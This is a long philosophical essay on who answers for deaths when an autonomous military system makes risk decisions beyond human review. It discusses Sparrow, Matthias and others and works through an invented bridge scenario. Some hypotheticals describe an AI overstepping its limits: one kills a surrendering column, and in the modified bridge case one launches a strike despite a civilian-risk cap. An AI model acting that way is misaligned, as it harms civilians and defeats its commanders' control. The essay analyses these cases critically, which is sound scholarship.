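# Who answers when an autonomous system makes risk decisions outside a military chain of command

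## Risk decisions, command, and what it means to hand them to a machine

In the military, a risk decision is a decision to accept or refuse a danger to one's own forces, to civilians or to the mission. A platoon leader makes one when ordering a patrol over open ground, and a general makes one when approving an air strike near houses. The person who decides normally has a superior who can ask for reasons, overrule the decision or punish them for it.

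Armed forces are now testing software that could take over part of this work. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that in US Air Force experiments in 2025, two companies' systems produced more than 6,000 solutions to 20 battlefield problems in an hour. They ranked each solution by the situation and the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose, method and end state. *Çin, Tayvan simülasyonunda yapay zeka komutanını sınadı*, a report on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, describes a Chinese simulation of a beach landing in which software managed the flow of command as units moved inland and kept working under heavy jamming. Neither trial put lives at stake. But an autonomous system, which chooses and carries out actions without further human input once activated, could make such decisions in a real battle when no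 human superior can review them. If someone dies as a result, it is unclear who should answer for it.

### What a chain of command does

The chain of command is the line of superiors and subordinates through which military authority passes down and answerability passes up. The Australian Defence Force's *Command* (2024), the manual its officers use to learn the subject, sets out both directions at length. It traces authority to a 1903 statute that gives command of the whole force to one officer, the Chief of the Defence Force. The Chief assigns parts of that command to other officers, who take orders from above and issue orders below, so at each level a particular person holds a known share of authority.

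A commander who delegates authority stays accountable for the mission, for subordinates' lives and for the resources used, so delegating makes another person accountable without relieving the commander. Commanders answer for what happens under their command "regardless of their personal knowledge, contribution or fault". The manual's example is General Joseph Votel, then head of US Central Command, who testified to the Senate in March 2017 about a raid in Yemen. The raid had led to the death of a serviceman, the loss of an aircraft and between four and twelve civilian casualties. Votel accepted responsibility for all of it as commander of the region.

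Command is the authority to decide and lead, with responsibility for the result, while control is the direction of how a task is carried out. The Australian Defence Force treats control as closer to a science, concerned with movement rates, fuel and weapons effects. Few people object to software that calculates fuel, but the dispute begins when software takes on part of command.

### Which parts of command a machine could perform

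The Australian Defence Force divides command into three things a commander has (responsibility, authority and accountability) and two things a commander does (make decisions and lead). The distinction is useful here because machines can plausibly do things, but it is much less clear what it would mean for them to have responsibility, authority or accountability.

Officers learn two ways of making decisions. The analytical method is to generate several options, compare them against criteria and choose the best, which is slow for a staff and fast for a computer. The intuitive method relies on an experienced commander recognising the pattern of a situation and taking the first workable solution. The manual recommends intuition for most tactical decisions, and argues that it would be a mistake to replace a person capable of intuitive and creative judgement with a system that is not. That argument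 dates from January 2024 and depends on the gap in ability between people and machines, which has narrowed a good deal since.

Software can do only part of leading. It can assign tasks and keep people informed. But under the manual, commanders should also be seen and heard, and share risk and hardship with their troops, and a program doesn't experience hardship.

The other three elements are hard to transfer for a different reason, which better software would not change. In the manual, authority goes to an individual and never to an institution or group. A state could order its soldiers to treat a program's instructions as binding, but the program would then have authority in roughly the way a traffic light does, where people must stop at red because a legislature made a rule. Accountability is even harder to transfer, because the sanctions that the Australian Defence Force lists for a failed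 commander (removal from command, court martial, dismissal and trial) all require someone with a career, a reputation or liberty to lose. Engineers can switch a program off or retrain it, and perhaps they should, but doing so does not hold anyone to account.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a framework for handing tasks to AI agents, uses a different definition, in which delegation includes a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) rules out transferring accountability to a technology. An identifiable official, the Accountable Officer, must answer for what each AI-enabled function does, and remains accountable after delegating authority to others. The first definition may work for a network of commercial software agents, but in an army it would leave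 the families of the dead with nobody to question.

*The Start Button Problem* (2025) offers a reason for siding with the Australians. A human delegate takes on some responsibility by accepting a task. A program cannot oppose its own start, so whoever presses the button activates it without delegating anything. The argument needs some repair, because soldiers are not free to refuse lawful orders either, yet they bear responsibility for how they carry them out, and today's language models do decline some requests. The relevant difference seems to be that a soldier can refuse and face personal consequences, and also faces them for doing the job badly. With that revision, the conclusion still holds for present systems.

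### The bridge case

The bridge case is an invented example. An AI battle manager, software that assigns tasks to units, directs soldiers and drones holding a bridge. Its human commander has capped the risk of death it may impose on each soldier at 5%. Enemy jamming then cuts the link to headquarters. The system estimates that a move across open ground carries a 4% risk of death per soldier, and it sends four soldiers. The expected loss, the number of soldiers multiplied by the chance that each dies, is 4 × 0.04, or 0.16 deaths. But the true risk was 20%, which makes the true expected loss 0.8 deaths, and two of the four die.

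The alternative was a strike with a 30% chance of killing two civilians, an expected loss of 0.6 lives. In version B of the case, the system launches the strike and both civilians die.

| Option | Danger | Expected deaths on the system's figures | True expected deaths | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 4% estimated, 20% true, for each of four soldiers | 0.16 | 0.8 | Two soldiers die |
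| Strike (version B) | 30% that two civilians die | 0.6 | 0.6 | Two civilians die |

The crossing looked almost four times safer than the strike on the system's figures, but the strike was less deadly on the true figures. That ranking counts a soldier's death and a civilian's death equally, and choosing to do so is itself a risk decision. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, treats the two differently by requiring forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, keep civilian harm proportionate and take precautions. The commander's 5% cap covers only soldiers, so it gives no guidance in version B.

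The deaths are strong evidence that the estimate was wrong, but they do not prove it. If the four soldiers' fates were independent, two or more would die about 0.9% of the time at a true risk of 4%, and about 18% of the time at a true risk of 20%. The outcome is therefore about twenty times more likely at the higher risk, but an inquiry would still have to find out how the system arrived at 4%. At a true risk of 20%, all four soldiers would survive about 41% of the time, and quite possibly nobody would then investigate the decision, though it would have been just as poor.

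### Estimating a risk, accepting it and answering for it

The case mixes three acts. Estimating a risk means working out how likely and how large a harm is. Accepting it means taking it on with the authority to do so. Answering for it comes afterwards, and means explaining the decision to someone entitled to ask and bearing the consequences.

The Australian Defence Force defines risk as the probability of harm to someone or something valued. A good enough model could in principle estimate that probability better than any officer, but no model settles whether to accept the risk. Commanders must first ask who owns the risk and, if it belongs to someone else, pass the decision up or down to that person. They must also rank what they value. In training, people generally come before equipment and equipment before the mission. On operations, the mission generally comes first, then people, then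 equipment, so the same 4% risk could be tolerable at the bridge but indefensible on an exercise.

Writers on the subject often treat estimating a risk and accepting it as one task. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) reviews the principles by which commanders give subordinates a purpose and let them choose the method. It calls risk acceptance well suited to machines because they can quantify risk and determine a course of action. That is a good reason to let a machine estimate a risk, but it doesn't show that the machine may accept it, which depends on whether someone with the authority to allow this has done so.

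Their fictional example shows the difference. A robot vehicle is carrying a wounded soldier to hospital, under orders to consult the commander before any deviation that adds more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a 7% detour, the message to the commander fails in a communications dead zone, and the vehicle goes ahead. Partway through the detour, the commander receives the notification and approves. The story ends well, but for some minutes the vehicle ran a risk that no person had accepted.

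The bridge case has the same gap and a worse outcome. The commander had accepted in advance any risk up to 5%. The system estimated the risk at 4% and acted, but the actual risk was 20%, which nobody had accepted.

Could a better-written limit close the gap? *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) describes a "delegation envelope" for AI agents. Inside the envelope the system acts, at its boundary it must ask, and outside it must escalate the matter or abstain. Four conditions, on meaning, evidence, procedure and institutional permission, define the envelope. Because a system can seldom be certain that they hold, the paper adds a version with probabilities. An action *a* of severity *R(a)* is authorised only if

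Pr(all four conditions hold) ≥ α(*R(a)*),

where the threshold α never falls as severity rises. The more serious the action, the surer the system has to be.

By comparison, the commander's order at the bridge is incomplete because it limits the risk without specifying how sure the system must be of its estimate. A fuller order might have required 95% confidence that the true risk was below 5%. A best guess of 4% with wide uncertainty would have failed that test, but a system that was confident and wrong would still have passed. Jamming could also cut the link the system needs to ask or escalate. That would leave abstaining, but staying put on a contested bridge also exposes soldiers to danger.

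### Autonomous leadership and three ways of being outside the chain

"Autonomous leadership" has no settled definition. In research on civilian workplaces, Wesche and Sonderegger (2019), in *When computers take the lead*, observed that computers had begun assigning tasks to human workers, found existing concepts inadequate and proposed "computer-human leadership". *Algorithmic leadership* distinguishes management by algorithms from leadership by algorithms. In military research, Payne (2020), of King's College London, described "autonomous commanders" that draw forces into combat in sequences the software determines. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) uses "full mission autonomy" for a system that receives a broad goal, then develops and executes its own plan of attack. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, would widen the term "autonomous weapons system" to include software that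 commands munitions and directs the force, provided that it can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

These usages differ on whether the system directs people or machines and whether it must be able to kill. Here, autonomous leadership means that a system sets tasks and allocates risk among people or machines without a human superior reviewing its decisions. This excludes decision-support systems, which recommend targets or courses of action to a human who formally decides. It also excludes a lone munition that picks its own target, because it sets no tasks for others.

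"Outside the chain of command" needs the same care, because a system can be outside it in time, in rank or in institution.

An autonomous system is outside the chain of command during any period when the communications link fails or events move too fast for commanders to intervene. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists both conditions among the risks specific to defence. Human subordinates have always had to deal with lost communications. The Australian Defence Force tells commanders to assume that communications will fail, and expects subordinates who cannot reach their superior to depart from the plan if necessary and report as soon as they can. Those subordinates become answerable to their superior again once contact is restored. Whether a machine can take the subordinate's place is disputed.

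A system can be outside the chain of command in rank even when its communications link works perfectly. This happens when nobody above it examines its decisions, either because the organisation has assigned no reviewer or because the reviewer approves everything. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) distinguishes formal authority from practical influence. A reviewer needs adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse, and routine approval without scrutiny protects little. *The Autonomous Conductor*, from the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, illustrates this with a conductor who stays on the podium while the tempo and the score come from elsewhere. Software can also add levels of command below the last human. Hepworth and colleagues expect a machine given a mission to divide it into parts and delegate those to other machines.

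A system is outside in institution when somebody beyond the armed forces, typically its maker, fixed the decision earlier in code or in a contract. This kind of control caused an open dispute in 2026, when the AI company Anthropic refused contract language allowing the US military to use its models for "all lawful purposes". *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* (Rosen, 2026) recounts that the Pentagon notified the company on 4 March that it was a supply-chain risk. Slashdot's *Pentagon Formally Designates Anthropic a Supply-Chain Risk* reproduces the official reasoning, that the military would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful use. The Pentagon objected to a restriction, but a maker also fixes part of the decision in advance when it permits an action. If a programmer at the manufacturer chose how heavily the battle manager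 weighs a civilian's death against a soldier's, then that programmer, not an officer, made part of the decision at the bridge before the battle began.

The jammed system at the bridge is outside the chain of command in time and, during the jamming, also in rank, because nobody reviews its orders, but it has not disobeyed. *The Agentic Database and Military Command* (Annett and Giordano, 2025) uses "insubordination by algorithm" for a system whose unforeseen behaviour exceeds its commander's intent. That description does not obviously fit a battle manager that stayed within its cap according to a mistaken estimate.

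### What it can mean to answer for a decision

People who ask who is responsible for the two deaths may be asking different questions. Some want to know whether anyone is morally to blame, meaning that a person acted wrongly and had enough knowledge and control to have done otherwise. Criminal liability is narrower. It leads to punishment by a court and generally requires *mens rea*, a guilty state of mind such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. Commanders can be criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes. Under Australia's Criminal Code, as the Australian Defence Force summarises it, a commander is liable if they knew of a subordinate's breach of the law of armed conflict, or were reckless about it, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or report it.

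Civil liability concerns compensation. It can fall on a state or a company, and in some areas of law it requires no fault.

The armed forces impose discipline themselves, and it requires much less than a criminal conviction does. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, gives the example of a US Navy captain who loses her command after a negligent collision that happens while she is asleep in her cabin. Filler concludes that a commander who delegates execution to a machine remains responsible, and that any accountability gap AI creates results from an institution's choices. The captain's case is good evidence that navies can hold someone to account without personal fault, but it does not settle whether she deserves to lose her command, which is a question of blame.

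The duty to explain is perhaps the most common of these. The Australian Defence Force says accountability is mostly not about punishment, because most errors come from misunderstood expectations or from a gap between what people expected of a unit and what it could do. The commander at the bridge might owe a full explanation of why the cap was 5% and what testing had justified trusting the system's estimates, without deserving blame.

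Good records help with this duty but are not enough to fulfil it. Filler distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached an output, from accountability, which attaches to a person. Annett and Giordano add that knowing which data weighed most in a recommendation does not explain why the action was right. Even reconstructing how the system reached its output may be impossible. *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force*, published in The Strategist, argues that electronic-warfare systems that learn in the field cannot meet Australia's demand for traceable inputs and outputs, although the policy makes individual officials personally accountable for what such systems do. Those officials would have to answer for decisions that nobody can fully explain.

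The two versions of the bridge case lead to different kinds of answering. Sending one's own soldiers into danger is ordinarily not a war crime, so the crossing is likely to lead to a disciplinary inquiry and a demand for explanation. The strike killed civilians, so it raises questions under the law of armed conflict and could lead to a criminal charge, even though it had the lower true expected loss.

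## The view that no one can fairly answer for the machine

A responsibility gap occurs when a harm seems to warrant blame or punishment but no one fairly deserves it. Some philosophers hold that autonomous weapons will regularly produce such gaps. If they are right, a competent inquiry into the deaths at the bridge could still find no one to blame, because no one involved had the control that blame requires.

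### Machines that their makers cannot predict

The term comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). He begins with the usual view that blaming someone is fair only if they knew the relevant facts and controlled their behaviour and its consequences.

Responsibility for ordinary machines is easy to assign. The manufacturer specifies how a device behaves, and an operator who uses it as specified takes over both control and responsibility. If a candle burns down a house in normal use, the owner is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is. Occasionally neither the manufacturer nor the operator has control. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is responsible and society bears the loss.

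Now suppose the vehicle learns. It stores pictures of the ground it has covered, with an estimate of how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses them to judge new ground. It misjudges a stretch and falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that caused the fall. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the vehicle relied on experience it gathered after landing. Matthias raises the same question of who is responsible when a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery and then runs into a child.

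These examples reflect a history of programmers losing control of their products. In conventional software, a person writes every instruction and can find and fix every mistake. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large table of numbers that nobody can read directly, so its makers can only test it and watch what it does. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, reduces their control further, because a system that learns this way on the job has to make some errors to improve. In Matthias's view, knowing the error rate does not settle who is responsible. Even if 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, any one of them can still make a mistake.

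Matthias thought society could not realistically give up such machines, and he did not propose a ban. He expected moral practice and legislation to have to deal with the responsibility gap. In 2023 he gave a more political answer, telling The Irish Times that closing the gap meant tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules.

Parts of the 2004 argument are out of date because many current models stop learning once their makers release them, so a machine that rewrites its own rules in the field is no longer the standard case. Prediction remains hard because neither users nor developers can see how a system gets from its inputs to its outputs, a problem Wood and Rebera (2026) call opacity in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*. A model may be too large to check in practice or impossible to understand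 even in principle, and they think systems trained on large datasets are usually both. Makers may also retrain a model within weeks, before anyone has finished reviewing the previous version.

Wood and Rebera imagine a security service whose opaque software flags an unarmed person as a threat. A human looks at the video, sees no weapon and prevents any harm. If the same software is inside an autonomous weapon beyond radio range, nobody can stop the attack. Users also cannot easily guard against such an error beforehand, because they may not know which mistakes are possible.

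Matthias's argument has a weak point, though. Unpredictability can explain why no one is to blame for a harm, but that leaves a responsibility gap only if someone ought to be held responsible. No one has to be when a vehicle gets stuck in a hole, as in his first Mars example. Societies already accept losses that are nobody's fault and pay for them through taxes and insurance, and they could treat a learning machine's mistakes the same way. A killing in war may be different, and the best-known argument about autonomous weapons is meant to show that someone must answer for it.

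### Sparrow's argument from just war

Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, describes an aircraft under the direction of an AI that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers. They have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The machine has made no targeting error and has not misunderstood its orders. It has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks whom to try. His answer can be set out in seven steps:

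1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, above all the deaths of civilians.
2. A weapon is therefore unethical if its nature makes it typically impossible to find such a person.
3. For a death that an autonomous weapon causes, the candidates are the people who designed or programmed it, the commander who ordered its use, and the machine.
4. The designers and programmers are not responsible, because an autonomous system can make choices that they neither predicted nor controlled.
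5. The commander is not responsible, because orders influence what the machine does but do not determine it.
6. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish it.
7. So it is unethical to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow defends the first premise mainly on grounds of respect. He argues that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. His practical reason is that nobody can prosecute war crimes without identifying those responsible. The word "typically" matters in the second premise because Sparrow accepts that every war includes accidents for which nobody can justly be held responsible. He objects to weapons that make this normal, and compares them to anti-personnel mines, whose users leave it to chance who dies.

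He gives two arguments against holding programmers responsible. First, if the makers disclosed that the weapon may attack the wrong targets, responsibility passes to those who send it into battle anyway. Second, holding programmers responsible for a truly autonomous system would be like holding parents responsible for the actions of children who have left home.

Sparrow concedes that an army could dock a machine's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but argues that none of this would count as punishment unless the machine suffered in a way that people found morally compelling. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. Sparrow adds that a machine that could suffer in that way would be a moral person, so an army that sent it into battle would still be risking a soldier's life.

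The argument depends most on its fifth premise, which concerns the commander. Sparrow says that making the commander responsible seems to be the only possible solution, and rejects it only because it would be unfair. His conclusion amounts to a choice between an injustice to the people the weapon may kill and an injustice to the officer who takes the blame. If there is a fair way to hold the officer responsible, the argument fails, even if Sparrow is right about programmers and machines.

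Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to hold the commander responsible because the machine makes a choice of its own, which comes between the order and the death. He doesn't think it is enough that the commander could not foresee what the machine would do, since an artillery officer cannot foresee where every shell will land and is still responsible for the decision to fire. His argument requires the machine to be enough of an agent to relieve the commander of responsibility, but not enough of one to bear it. He admits that the nature of the machine's choice must remain "somewhat mysterious".

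*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a reply in the same journal, calls that combination incoherent. It argues that the machine is responsible if it really decides, and that people are responsible if it doesn't. Sparrow has an answer in his comparison with child soldiers. Children make real decisions in battle and their commanders do not fully control them, but they are not fit subjects for punishment.

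The comparison with child soldiers is good evidence that such a middle ground exists, but weaker evidence that nobody answers for what happens there. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, of recruiting children under 15 and using them in hostilities, not of the individual acts they committed. An officer who releases an autonomous weapon could likewise answer for releasing it. Sparrow might object that someone must answer for the killing itself. But a gunner who hits the wrong house also answers for a decision to fire, and Sparrow finds that sufficient.

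### How much ignorance excuses a commander

Wood and Rebera say that machines execute processes and do not choose at all. If they are right, no machine yet falls in Sparrow's middle ground. But the commander's ignorance remains, and Matthias's version of the argument depends only on that. The question is then how far that ignorance can fairly excuse the commander.

Suppose an autonomous weapon attacks a wrong target on one mission in 100, and a commander sends it out 100 times. If the missions are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The commander could not have known which mission would go wrong, but could hardly be surprised that one did. Matthias is right that a statistic does not predict the individual case, but the person who relied on it may still have something to answer for.

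Gunners have firing tables, but a commander using an opaque system may not know its error rate. That ignorance is a poor excuse. As Wood and Rebera note, using an unpredictable system may be negligent if its user can foresee that the unpredictability will lead to danger. A commander who knows the error rate has accepted it, perhaps for good reasons that they can explain, but one who uses the system with no idea of the rate is risking other people's lives without knowing how great the risk is. A commander has a proper excuse only if they had good evidence that the rate was low when it was in fact high.

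This leaves a much smaller gap than Sparrow's. Sparrow now seems reluctant to apply his argument to weapons already in use. In a 2026 Jacobin interview, *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here*, he discusses a Russian drone that killed three Ukrainian civilians at a petrol station. News reports had called the drone fully autonomous, but Sparrow doubts it because people chose gas tanks as the kind of target, chose the station and launched the drone towards it.

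Benedikt Bussmann, an ethicist who joined the arms maker Rheinmetall in October 2026, discusses the same attack in *KI im Krieg*, an interview in the Austrian magazine trend. He says responsibility stays with those who sent the system out knowing they could not fully control it. As an arms maker's employee, he has an interest in placing responsibility with the user, although he adds that developers have responsibilities too. His answer seems right for a drone that flies at gas tanks, but it is harder to defend for a battle manager that weighs soldiers against civilians, because much more is still undecided when its commander switches it on.

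Keeping a human in the loop to approve each attack would avoid the problem, but in 2007 Sparrow expected this solution to be temporary. Battles are speeding up, he argued, and the enemy would target the communications links early, as in the jamming at the bridge.

### Replies that deny the gap or relocate it

Peter Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, challenges people who worry about these gaps to say exactly when one occurs and why it would be bad. The first challenge is a fair criticism of much of the debate, and the case of the commander with good but misleading evidence is one possible answer to it. On the second, Königs argues that neither the consequences of gaps nor the rules of just war give much reason to worry.

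The best counterargument is that if nobody can be punished for what a machine does, a government would have an incentive to use machines for acts that would put its soldiers in prison. A responsibility gap that armed forces can create on purpose is worse than an occasional blameless accident. But a government that created such a gap would be to blame for it, which rather supports Königs's suspicion that true gaps are hard to find.

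Daniel Tigard (2021) goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, arguing that responsibility is a flexible process that people keep adapting and can extend to new technologies. This is persuasive for explanation and compensation, because people can decide that a machine's operator must explain its failures or compensate its victims, and that decision creates the duty. It is less persuasive for punishment. If an army adopted a practice of jailing the nearest officer whenever a machine killed someone, the practice would still be unfair.

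Oimann and Tollon (2024) help explain why the two sides make so little progress. They find that researchers often talk past each other because they don't state their assumptions about responsibility, especially about whether being responsible or the practice of blaming comes first. One tradition holds that people are responsible because of facts about them, such as what they knew and controlled, and that fair blame depends on those facts. Another holds that being responsible depends on the practice of blaming. Matthias writes in the first tradition when he makes control a condition of responsibility, while Tigard's reply fits the second much better. Where a prison sentence is at stake, the first seems the safer assumption because it protects people who did nothing wrong.

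Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny the responsibility gap on different grounds. They argue that no one is to blame for some of the harms machines cause, and that designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame for the rest. In their view, people should build autonomous machines so that the risk they pose is morally acceptable. This requires the machines to imitate what philosophers call guidance control, roughly a responsible person's ability to respond to reasons for and against acting. A machine that falls short of this standard has a control gap, which they consider the real problem. The bridge system's estimate of 4% for a 20% risk would probably be an example, because the system failed to respond to a real danger.

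This is the most useful of the replies for an engineer, since it concerns something that can be fixed before anyone dies. It is less useful to an inquiry, because someone has to decide what level of risk is acceptable, and the reply leaves open who has the authority to do that on a battlefield. Sparrow could also object that calling a death "blameless" settles the relatives' question too quickly. A death may be blameless in the sense that no individual was careless, even though the decision to fight with such machines was wrong.

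### Too many people, or one volunteer

Kiener (2025) accepts that AI creates a serious challenge about responsibility but, in direct contrast to Matthias, describes it as abundance, in which many people are responsible for the same harm. In the bridge case, those responsible might include the commander who chose 5%, the engineers who trained the system to judge terrain, the testers who passed it and the officials who bought it.

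The reply is strong against Sparrow's list of candidates, which omits the testers who pass a weapon and the officials who buy it. It also avoids the common mistake of treating responsibility as a fixed quantity, with each person's share shrinking as more people join in. If two guards both sleep through a burglary, neither is only half as guilty because the other slept too.

But people can contribute to a harm without being at fault. Each guard was at fault because he had a duty and failed in it. If the engineers, the testers and the commander all did careful work, naming more contributors will not identify anyone to blame. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the supposed gap comes down to one of two older problems, depending on how one understands the agency of an AI system. One is the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a harm that it is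 hard to hold any of them responsible. The other is whether a group can be responsible as a group. Armies have long experience of the first. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies to Sparrow that the military chain of command already settles who is responsible. That may work if each rank has defined duties, but some of the people on Kiener's list are civilians in companies, whom no commander can order to explain themselves.

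Another proposal would make someone responsible by consent. On the "blank check" view, a commander can and must accept, in advance, liability to blame and punishment for any harm that autonomous weapons under their command cause. This seems to meet the first half of Sparrow's minimal condition of respect, which is that someone should accept responsibility for the decision to kill, or be capable of being held responsible for it. Accepting liability may also make commanders more careful before the battle, since an officer who could go to prison for harm the machine causes has a strong reason to ask how well it was tested, and to refuse to use it if the answer is unsatisfactory.

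Agreeing to be punished doesn't make a person guilty. If someone volunteers to serve another person's sentence for theft, a court should refuse, however sincere the offer. Consent makes most sense for burdens that people can transfer, such as debts, and blame does not seem to be one of them. The consent may also not be free, because an officer who declines to sign could lose the command. And a blank check could let more senior people escape responsibility too easily, if they can point to a signature when asked why they bought the system.

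Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, makes a milder proposal, which he calls taking answerability. People can make themselves morally answerable for harm that an AI system causes, either before or after it happens. This avoids the worst of the unfairness, because a person can owe an explanation without deserving punishment. It would also give the relatives someone to question. But it does not close the gap as Sparrow understands it. He asks whom to try for a war crime, so he is unlikely to be satisfied by a volunteer who explains the harm but faces no punishment.

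### Asking before anyone is killed

All of these replies concern what to do after someone has died. Elke Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, argues that the discussion has become too narrow. She writes that the large literature on the gap has not resolved it in a way that takes wider ideas of moral responsibility seriously. Attention has gone instead to making systems comply with the law of armed conflict and to building "responsible AI". She thinks this work matters, but that lawful conduct is not always ethical. She would ask whether present conduct is likely to lead to a more violent future, instead of how to make weapons legally compliant.

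She argues from the Latin root of "responsibility", which means pledging something in return. The word therefore implies a relation between people, in which those on the receiving end of force count as humans and not as data points. In an earlier essay, *On the new demise of ethics* (Schwarz, 2025), she is concerned that moral agency, which includes the capacity to take responsibility, will be lost. That capacity requires time to reflect, but militaries want AI for its speed. She also objects to treating the ethics of killing as a calculation, such as the table of expected deaths in the bridge case, with 0.16 on one line and 0.6 on another. Filler similarly worries that leaders will use confidence scores and validation procedures as "moral insulation", and come to feel that a killing was technically authorised and not their own act.

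One objection is that commanders compared likely losses long before they had computers, and one who refused to would probably get more people killed. Another is that Schwarz's central question is hard to put to any particular person. No officer decides alone whether the future will be more violent, but the families of the dead would still want to know who launched the strike.

Sparrow's argument also applies before deployment, since it concludes that armies should not deploy these weapons. But he would ask whether someone could justly answer for the deaths afterwards, while Schwarz would ask whether the weapon makes killing easier and more frequent. Her question would remain even if a commander had accepted responsibility for every death. Sparrow has since moved somewhat closer to her view, and in *Robots and respect* (2016) he bases his case against autonomous weapons on respect for the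 people they target.

In the bridge case, Schwarz's approach would focus on the weeks before the battle, when someone gave a machine the power to choose between risking soldiers and risking civilians in a place where any competent officer would expect jamming. That person could have asked then whether doing so was acceptable.

### The gap at the bridge

The crossing is close to Matthias's learning vehicle, because in both cases a machine misjudged the ground. The commander did not order the move, did not know that the true risk was 20%, and could not intervene once the jamming began. That may excuse the commander. Whether the makers also have an excuse depends on how the system was tested, which the case leaves open. If nobody tested its estimates for open ground under fire, somebody was careless and there is no responsibility gap. If the testing was thorough and no reasonable test would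 have revealed the error, nobody deserves blame.

Even then, the crossing probably leaves no responsibility gap. If a lieutenant had made the same honest misjudgement on the same evidence, the army would probably call it a tragic mistake and try to learn from it. If blame does not seem called for when a person makes the error, it is hard to see why it would be when a machine does. Sparrow's first premise adds little here, since he explains it mainly as something armies owe to their enemies and to civilians.

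Version B resembles Sparrow's example of the surrendering column because the machine made no error. It correctly estimated the danger to the civilians. A human officer who launched the same strike would have to show that it was worth that danger, and would deserve blame if it was not, but in Version B no human judged whether it was.

But the commander also has less of an excuse than in the crossing. The commander could have foreseen that a system holding a bridge, with strikes available, would sooner or later face a choice between soldiers and civilians. Leaving civilians out of the cap was a human failure. That is enough for moral blame, though whether it could support a criminal charge depends on the commander's state of mind (*mens rea*).

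The view that no one can fairly answer is strongest in a modified version of the case. Suppose that the commander had also forbidden any strike with more than a 5% chance of killing a civilian, that long and careful tests had shown the system obeying such limits, and that it launched the strike anyway for reasons that nobody can recover from the model. Blame seems called for, because the system knowingly broke a rule that protects civilians. Yet the commander set the right limit and had good evidence that it would hold, and the makers had no warning. On Kiener's abundance view, many people would be responsible, but all of them were careful. Holding the commander to a blank check would mean punishing an officer who did everything properly. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp could describe the defect accurately, but would have to say that no one is to blame for the deaths.

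Such a case is possible, and it is a full responsibility gap. But it supports Sparrow's case for a ban only if it is typical of the weapon. That depends on how often good tests miss failures of this kind, which philosophical argument cannot settle. The excuse also weakens after the first such strike, because every later commander knows that the system can break its limits and has less of a claim to be surprised when it happens again. The exception is a model that its makers retrain every few weeks, because evidence about the old version may reveal little about the new one.

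## The view that the commander who set the limits answers

On one view, whoever set a machine's limits is responsible for what it does under them, even if nobody was watching at the time. A commander who cannot stop a machine during a battle still decided to send it there, and probably also decided where it could go, how long it would run and what it could attack. This view fits the Australian rule that commanders stay accountable for what they delegate. It challenges Sparrow, who thought it unfair to hold an officer responsible for a choice the machine made.

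### The demand for meaningful human control

In 2013 Richard Moyes, of the campaign group Article 36, called on the British government to insist on "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. The phrase has come to mean that people must understand a weapon system, and be able to intervene in what it does, well enough to remain responsible for it. Hepworth and colleagues, drawing on two earlier reviews, list four things that definitions usually require: training and clear information for operators; a way for them to intervene and enough time to use it; a reliable and predictable system; and a framework of accountability that covers the system from design to retirement.

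The demand for intervention is the most problematic, because nobody can intervene in a jammed system. Wood (2026) argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that requiring direct control over every attack amounts to a ban. This requirement would rule out defences that shoot down incoming missiles without waiting for a person. It could also rule out ordinary munitions that split into several warheads, since nobody can foresee the exact conditions when each one strikes.

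Some campaigners would accept the first half of this, because they openly want a ban. They could also exempt weapons that fire only at missiles. But Wood is right that the demand, taken literally, would rule out weapons that few people object to, which is a good reason to ask whether control could take another form.

### Extending a commander's will, or offloading it

Wood's argument begins with an office thermostat. Someone sets it to 72°F, and it adjusts the heating all day without further input. The person who set it still controls the temperature. Wood then imagines a smarter thermostat that learns how warm its owner feels, and cools the room on a day when the owner wears a thick sweater. The thermostat cannot detect that a visiting colleague has a medical condition and may fall ill in the cold. In Wood's view, the owner still controls the temperature but has used that control badly,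 perhaps out of forgetfulness.

Wood argues against an influential theory that the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018. It holds that a system is under meaningful human control only if it responds to the relevant moral reasons ("tracking") and its behaviour traces back to a person with a proper moral understanding of it ("tracing"). They concluded that autonomous weapons fail the tracking condition. Wood replies that international law has never required weapons to respond to reasons. A grenade cannot tell a soldier from a child, so anyone throwing one into a building has to think beforehand about who may be inside.

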